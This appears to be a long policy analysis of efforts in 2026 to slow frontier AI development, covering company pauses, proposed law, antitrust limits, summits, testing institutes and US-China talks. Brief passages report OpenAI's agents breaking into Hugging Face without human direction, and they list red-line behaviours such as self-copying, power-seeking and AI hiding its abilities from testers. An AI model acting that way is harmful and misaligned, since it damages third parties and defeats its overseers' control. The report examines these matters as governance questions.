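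| Company and month (2026) | What stopped | What lay outside the halt | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and the largest planned run | Other development, at a slower pace | Two weeks; until 28 August for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August | External cyber evaluations and riskier training exercises | Other training | Several weeks for the exercises |
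| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Less capable models | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, already released | Open |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next flagship model | Smaller-scale research | At least six weeks |

Of these steps, Anthropic's delay comes closest to a precautionary pause, but six weeks is short compared with a year, the lower of the two figures Amodei gave in September. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up, because large projects often start late for ordinary reasons.

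A delay is different from a slower pace. A company that loses six weeks and then works at its usual speed still makes 88% of a normal year's progress. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. To return to its old pace, Anthropic would have to give up half of each year's progress, or 26 weeks' worth.

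Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks would use up about 70% of a two-month lead. If a company had no lead, the delay would make its next model safer if it used the time well, but a rival could reach the same level on the original date.

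Amodei responds that good practices spread between companies, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices after hearing this from a few people. There was some evidence of this in September, when Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have and OpenAI promised to do the same. But letting evaluators in hurts a company much less than falling behind. When Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI responded within hours with its proposal for capability tiers, but did not announce a delay.

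Even the less demanding promise has been hard to keep. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that neither company gives these evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

### Asking for a law

Anthropic had called in June for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that early policy measures were at least a year behind AI's progress. The employees' letter "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July and eventually gathered more than 1,300 signatures, according to the Institute for Progress. The signatories addressed the US government, but they also have some power over their employers, because the companies compete hard for researchers. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, used that power in September when he resigned and accused both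 Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of gambling with people's lives.

In his November essay Amodei went further and outlined a federal law based on five principles. UA.News describes them in some detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a model before each new training run and before using the model internally, as well as before selling it. They would report serious incidents publicly.
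2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The regulator could block the release of a model that was too dangerous.
3. Every frontier company would have embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more powerful successors without human involvement.
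5. The law would pace the frontier, either by limiting the computing power that companies devote to capabilities or by barring models above certain capability thresholds until safety measures catch up. Amodei prefers thresholds, set by an agency.

The fifth principle, like OpenAI's capability tiers, amounts to a conditional pause, even though Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build AI first, its benefits are great, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He rejects a halt that applies to everyone regardless of their safeguards. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included all the relevant parties, including China.

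Under the fourth principle, a company could not use a significantly more powerful new model to improve later ones for roughly the first 60 to 90 days, except in narrow cases such as safety work. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. Amodei compares this restriction to the control rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

The effect depends on how much the new model would have sped up research. Suppose the company carries on with its old model during the waiting period, and would need longer than that period to finish the next model with old tools alone. Then:

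time added = d × (1 − 1/s)

Here d is the waiting period and s is how many times faster research goes with the new model than with the old one. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays the next model by seven days and a 90-day wait delays it by 45. If it makes research ten times faster, the delays are about 13 and 81 days. So the rule causes little delay while AI contributes little to research, and the most when automation is moving fastest.

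A company could weaken the rule by building a series of slightly better models, none of them "significantly more powerful" than the last. The exception for safety work could also be hard to police, because a training method that makes a model more reliable may make it more capable too.

Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but doubts that the tests and risk reports would have much force. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's SB 53 and another that it treats as the real one. A company willing to ignore the purpose of a reporting law could follow its wording and still behave much worse than Anthropic.

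### Who would gain from a slowdown

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) replied in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". But people can be sincere and still propose rules that benefit them.

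Il Foglio describes how voluntary restraint could become a competitive advantage for Anthropic. The company accepts embedded evaluators and then asks governments to impose them on competitors. This burden is a disadvantage while Anthropic bears it alone, but once the law extends it to everyone, it can become an advantage over companies less able to bear it. The economist Bruce Yandle used the term "Bootleggers and Baptists" for this kind of alliance, after the bans on Sunday alcohol sales that Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they profited. Il Foglio argues that Anthropic plays both roles.

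Evaluators may not be fully independent of the companies they evaluate. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, METR receives part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. That is an average of $200 million a year, which gives Accenture a strong reason not to upset Anthropic. This problem would be smaller if the regulator chose the evaluators and companies paid for them through a fee.

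Critics gained another argument in October, when a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. One of the company's lobbyists promised changes, including on whether federal rules would override state laws. On the other side, UA.News cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who points out that industries usually capture regulation slowly and in private. The debate over AI is taking place in the open, and much of the public distrusts the industry.

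Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, raising about $81 billion, and they rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. Investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would hurt the company much. That fits the suspicion that a slowdown protects the leading companies, but it also fits a belief that safer models will sell better, and a single day's trading can have many causes.

Amodei's principles are aimed at frontier models, so their effect on newcomers would depend on where the agency set the thresholds and how much an evaluation cost. The principles could be written to require nothing of a company well behind the leaders.

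Some industry leaders think a coordinated slowdown is unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied this on 15 September, citing Meta's decision to delay a model as an example of how each company can judge when to wait. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, said at a Paris conference in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that developing it in the open was the way to make it safe. Both have interests of their own, since Huang sells chips to companies that are racing and Zuckerberg runs a company that is trying to catch up. Zuckerberg's example is also limited, because a company that can judge its own model well still can't control how fast its rivals move.

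President Trump's opposition matters because two of the three steps in Amodei's September plan need governments. A company can accept the first step, embedded evaluators, on its own. The second is coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third is coordination with governments such as China's. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes Trump's reply that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei wants to keep American export controls on chips while seeking China's cooperation on safety.

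### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Amodei conceded in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging". The main obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Any company may decide on its own to produce less, but competitors that agree to do so together look like a cartel, because customers can no longer turn to a rival that offers more.

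Holland & Knight explain that a court could judge a slowdown agreement in two ways. Some agreements, including price fixing and plain restrictions on output, are illegal per se, so the court doesn't consider whether they did any good. For others, courts apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. An agreement to develop better models more slowly could count as a restriction on output, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal.

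Two Supreme Court cases show why good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court refused to weigh that argument, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers for poor defendants in Washington who had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers had argued that better pay would mean better representation. Even under the rule of reason, companies would have to show a benefit to competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe isn't obviously one.

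Holland & Knight contrast a promise by AI companies to slow down together with a promise to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. The second is far easier to defend under antitrust law, and a federal law on cooperative research gives such ventures partial protection. But joint research alone would not slow the race between the companies.

Much of the public argument has confused talking about safety with agreeing to slow down. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety and had been doing so for several weeks (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Several experts agreed, noting that American authorities already allow companies to share information about cybersecurity. The lawyer Evan Miller also sees more room for joint safety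 work than the debate suggests, and describes several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. They may all be right about safety talks, but that would not make it legally safer for the same companies to agree not to train larger models before a set date.

This is a problem for companies in an assurance game, where each would slow down if it were confident that the others would too. The simplest way to build that confidence is to exchange promises, but American competitors may break the law by doing so. Each company can still announce its own plans, as Anthropic did in November, and hope that the others follow.

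Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an antitrust exemption and new regulations. He was speaking personally and did not name Anthropic. He worried that regulation would keep newcomers out while the exemption let established companies stop competing with one another. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by 7 October companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, and that the administration was calling the effort "moat-digging".

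A friendlier administration could decline to prosecute, but states and private parties could still sue, so a secure exemption would have to come from Congress. Congress could also order all frontier companies to slow down. The companies would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with each other, and American competition law generally allows rivals to lobby together for such a law. This gives Amodei a practical reason to prefer legislation.

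### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its title, the one-page document is about frontier AI in general. An executive order issued the same day directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

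Each company agreed to four layers of control. It will monitor its models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing. One company could therefore hire a demanding evaluator and another a lenient one, and both would comply with the Accord.

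It does extend outside evaluation beyond Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised it, to companies that had not, including Meta and xAI. It also gives directors a defined responsibility, which could make it harder for them to say after an incident that they weren't told. A company that ignored the controls it had publicly promised might even face claims that it misled customers or investors.

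The Accord does not change the pace of AI development. It contains no capability threshold, no limit on compute and no condition under which anyone must stop. Its text, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, starts from the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is much closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. Zuckerberg called the commitments a "significant positive step".

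The signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. The president's signature may make them less nervous about meeting, but it can't exempt them from the Sherman Act if they discuss slowing down.

The Accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Their report is due around the beginning of February 2027, shortly after Anthropic has to decide whether to begin its postponed training run.

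## What the global AI summits have produced

In 2023 twelve members of the European Parliament asked for a summit where governments would agree on preliminary principles for developing, controlling and deploying very powerful AI. Governments have since held four summits, in Britain, South Korea, France and India. The next is due in Geneva in June 2027.

A summit can produce a shared statement, which requires little of the governments that sign it. It can set up a standing body, such as a scientific panel or a testing institute, that continues its work after the summit. It can obtain commitments from companies, which risk their reputations by breaking them. Or it can create a binding obligation, which gives somebody the power to penalise whoever breaks it. Making companies pause against their wishes requires a binding obligation. The weaker results can still lead to one, as the Vienna Convention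 led to binding limits on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The parliamentarians wanted Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden to call the summit. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called it instead, inviting governments and companies to Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and gave the developers of those models a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring their safety, including through testing.

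This was roughly what the parliamentarians had asked for in their letter less than seven months earlier. But the governments promised only to study the risks together and to write their own policies, which could differ with national circumstances. They did not say what a developer should do with a model that fails its tests.

The Seoul summit of 21 and 22 May 2024 came closer than any other to setting the kind of threshold a pause would need. On the first day, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the second, ministers from 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, this work would include agreeing when a model's capabilities would be too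 dangerous without safeguards, for example because it could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. China took part in the ministers' meeting but signed neither text.

The ministers wanted proposals for these thresholds ready by the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, but the countries there agreed on none. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

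In February 2026 the United States and Britain again signed a summit declaration, this time in New Delhi. Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted 86 countries and two international organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later gave a total of 91. Bhavsar's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) lists China and the EU among the signatories. Most of the declaration's seven themes are about spreading AI's benefits, such as wider access to AI resources, economic growth and training workers. One theme is secure and trusted AI, for which the signatories welcomed a voluntary collection of tools, tests and good practices.

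| Summit | Who agreed to the main text | Notable absences | Bodies and projects | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None among the leading AI powers | International scientific report; first safety institutes | Access for government testers before release |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 nations (ministers) | China | Network of safety institutes | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds |
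| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | Current AI, a fund for public-interest AI | Mainly investment |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, later 91 in all | None among the leading AI powers | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and knowledge | Data on how people use AI; tests in more languages |

None of the four summits created a binding obligation. The parliamentarians' request was modest enough that the Bletchley summit arguably met it, but no later summit has turned the general principles into a rule about when a developer must not build or release a model.

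### The International AI Safety Report

After the Bletchley summit, the British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead a "State of the Science" report to build a shared understanding of frontier AI's capabilities and risks. This became the International AI Safety Report. About 30 countries, the EU, the United Nations and the OECD nominate advisers, but Bengio and the writers decide what goes in. They published an interim version in May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, and full reports in January 2025 and February 2026, each also shortly before a summit.

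The report summarises evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Where experts disagree, as they do about how likely people are to lose control of AI, it describes the disagreement. This makes the report easier for rival governments to accept. It also gives negotiators some of the numbers they would need to set a compute limit, such as how fast training runs are growing and how quickly methods are improving.

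However, the estimates of how quickly methods improve range from twofold to sixfold a year. Two governments could therefore accept the whole report and still disagree by two years about when better methods would make a limit ten times weaker.

AI also changes too fast for an annual report to stay current, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025. The United States backed the first full report but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed to *Time*.

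### The institutes that test models

Britain opened the first AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own while the summit was under way. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed on a basis for cooperation between such institutes in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China did not join, but several Chinese institutions formed their own counterpart in early 2025.

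The institutes mainly test models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Members of the network have also run the same tests on the same model to compare results, and found that small differences in the set-up could change the score. Any capability threshold depends on this work. If American and British testers measure the same model and disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold, a treaty that relies on that threshold won't work between allies, let alone rivals.

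Both founding institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute (AISI) and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both tested GLM-5.2 in 2026. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. The new names reflect a narrower focus, since AISI said it would concentrate on crime and national security and leave out bias and free speech. But AISI still covers the risks that matter most for a pause, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

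The larger weakness is that neither institute can stop a release. Companies let them test models voluntarily. Four developers agreed at Bletchley to give Britain's institute access before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three had not done so by late April 2024. Access has improved since. The law Dario Amodei proposed in November includes the power to block frontier models, and an institute that already tests them would be the obvious place to put a regulator with that power.

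### Whether companies kept the Seoul commitments

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that 16 companies signed the commitments at Seoul and four joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable and explaining how it would stay below them. If it could not stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model. On paper, the 20 companies have therefore agreed to a conditional pause, with each setting its own thresholds.

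In 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published safety policies, or 60% of those that signed the Seoul commitments. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published theirs before the summit, so it did not prompt all 12. The eight signatories that METR did not list include two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (the developer of GLM-5.2). DeepSeek and Moonshot never signed, so the commitments are weakest among the open-weight developers who would keep going if the leading companies stopped.

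The documents the companies published were often vague. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded the 12 documents on 65 criteria taken from industries where accidents kill people, and gave them scores from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. These are demanding standards for a young industry, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. But if outsiders can't interpret a threshold, they can't tell whether a company has crossed it.

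The evidence on conduct comes from individual cases:

- xAI published only a draft by the Paris deadline, and the draft applied to future models. It missed its own date for a final version, which appeared in August 2025, after the company had released Grok 4.
- Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took weeks to publish a detailed account of its safety tests. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments.
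- Anthropic's decision in February 2026 that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors is hard to square with a promise not to develop a model whose risks it can't control.

Nobody has the authority to rule on whether a company has broken the Seoul commitments, so a company accused of doing so can deny it. The summit's most lasting effect may therefore be on legislation. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU expects something similar under its code of practice for general-purpose models. These frameworks were easier to require because much of the industry had publicly agreed to write them, though legislators might have thought of the idea without the summit, since some companies already had frameworks.

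### Are the summits worth having?

Supporters say the summits brought China into the talks, which the pause letter's organiser had considered essential. China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. But it did not sign at Seoul, where governments tried to be specific about dangerous capabilities, and the United States did not sign in Paris. The only summit texts that both countries have signed are the broadest ones. Signing a statement that requires nothing of them can show that they are willing to talk, but it is weak evidence that they would accept a limit.

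Critics often complain that the summits drifted from safety to investment. The official names partly reflect this, changing from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit and then the AI Impact Summit. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. In New Delhi, India's technology minister claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

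Not everybody regrets the summits' wider agenda. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the New Delhi summit as a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits. Most of the countries that signed have no frontier developer and can't do much about frontier risks, but access to AI affects them directly. If the goal is a forum for everyone, it is reasonable to accept a wider agenda in return for wider membership. But limiting the most powerful models depends far more on agreement among two or three governments than on the other 80, and the wider agenda leaves those two or three less time to discuss limits.

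The summits are also infrequent, with sixteen months between New Delhi and Geneva. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 8.5 times as large by the end of that gap. If methods also become three times more efficient each year, effective compute will have grown about 37-fold. According to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026), the Swiss have two priorities for the meeting on 21 and 22 June 2027: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports that Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, will lead the preparations. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit, in 2028.

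The bodies the summits created are the best answer to the criticism that summits are slow. AISI can test a model without waiting for Geneva, and Bengio's team could publish updates between editions of the report. If governments had stopped after Bletchley, they would still have the report and the institutes, though perhaps not the network. So the case for the early summits is fairly strong. It is weaker for continuing the series in its present form, because Paris and New Delhi added little that would help anyone slow down or check frontier development.

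### The United Nations and the Shanghai organisation

The United Nations has permanent staff and a seat for every country, both of which the summit series lacks. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'* reports that the panel's preliminary findings, in July, included the difficulty of controlling AI. Several thousand people from more than 170 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva the same month, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

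The company leaders have asked the UN for more than the United States will accept. On 23 September Sam Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Amodei called for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. China's ambassador supported stronger regulation and emergency response. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulator and said cooperation should focus on sharing best practices. A day earlier, President Trump had told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

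In September, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he wanted a "serious international summit" on AI but that there was no time to prepare one during the General Assembly. On 23 November, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked member states to set up by next year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). A pause would need similar measures, but he can't make governments adopt them.

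China has meanwhile built its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by Chinese state media outlet Xinhua, names China, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the founding members. WAICO is supposed to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that China's president, Xi Jinping, presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South.

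WAICO has a stronger legal form than anything the summits set up, because its members signed a founding agreement. Its reported aims do not include limiting training or conducting inspections. An opinion article in The Brussels Times (2026) describes it as a body centred on open-source models and developing countries, and argues that talk of responsible governance is also a business opportunity for China. If so, WAICO would tend to spread AI rather than restrain it. It could still be useful later, because an agreement between the United States and China would need other countries to join, and many of WAICO's members are unlikely to follow an American lead.

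According to the same article, Europe has largely become a spectator. Von der Leyen, whom the parliamentarians had asked to convene the first summit, endorsed pacing in September 2026, and eight EU countries supported a call at the UN to control frontier models. Neither the endorsement nor the call had any visible effect on Trump and Xi.

### An incident line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have been trying to talk about AI risk for three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to open discussions. When officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit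 a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two presidents still agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

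Few details of the channel are public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, neither government had said who would staff it, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert. They also had not announced a date for the next round of talks, which was due that month. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected the talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary did not mention such checks.

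In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The attack on Hugging Face shows why. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing could have known for those four days that somebody was attacking it from American machines, while Washington would have had nothing to report because OpenAI didn't know its agents were responsible. A hotline could not have prevented a misunderstanding during that time.

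Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included this agreement. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

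Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. China is near enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept a limit now. He still sees the dialogue as a way to build confidence, and the draft treaty to limit training would also begin with confidence-building measures. Incident reports would give each government some evidence about whether the other is losing control of its models. That evidence is valuable in the assurance game because a country that fears a catastrophe is more likely to stop if it believes its rival fears one too. But neither country could learn from an incident line whether the other had stopped training.

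### Red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international "red lines" for AI. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that they wanted the red lines to be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not.

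The signatories did not specify the lines. Many of them had signed an earlier statement that did. It called for a ban on AI that copies itself without permission, seeks power, carries out cyberattacks on its own, or hides its abilities from testers. Leaving the lines open made it easier to collect signatures, but left governments to do the hardest part, specifying them, in 15 months. Transformer predicted at the time that American opposition would keep the call from having much effect.

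That prediction has held up. On 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking governments to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted common safety limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). Guterres has asked for a framework by next year, so he already assumes that the deadline will pass. Companies have accepted the controls in the White House Accord voluntarily, and no government can enforce the accord against them.

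The attack on Hugging Face arguably crossed one of the lines in the earlier statement, because OpenAI's agents broke into another company without human direction. OpenAI decided for itself how to respond, and no international body had a rule to apply or the right to inspect.

The closest things to international red lines are the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and the 2026 one on military decisions. Neither comes with inspections or penalties. Both restrict what armed forces do with AI, so a company could train a model of any size or capability without breaching either.
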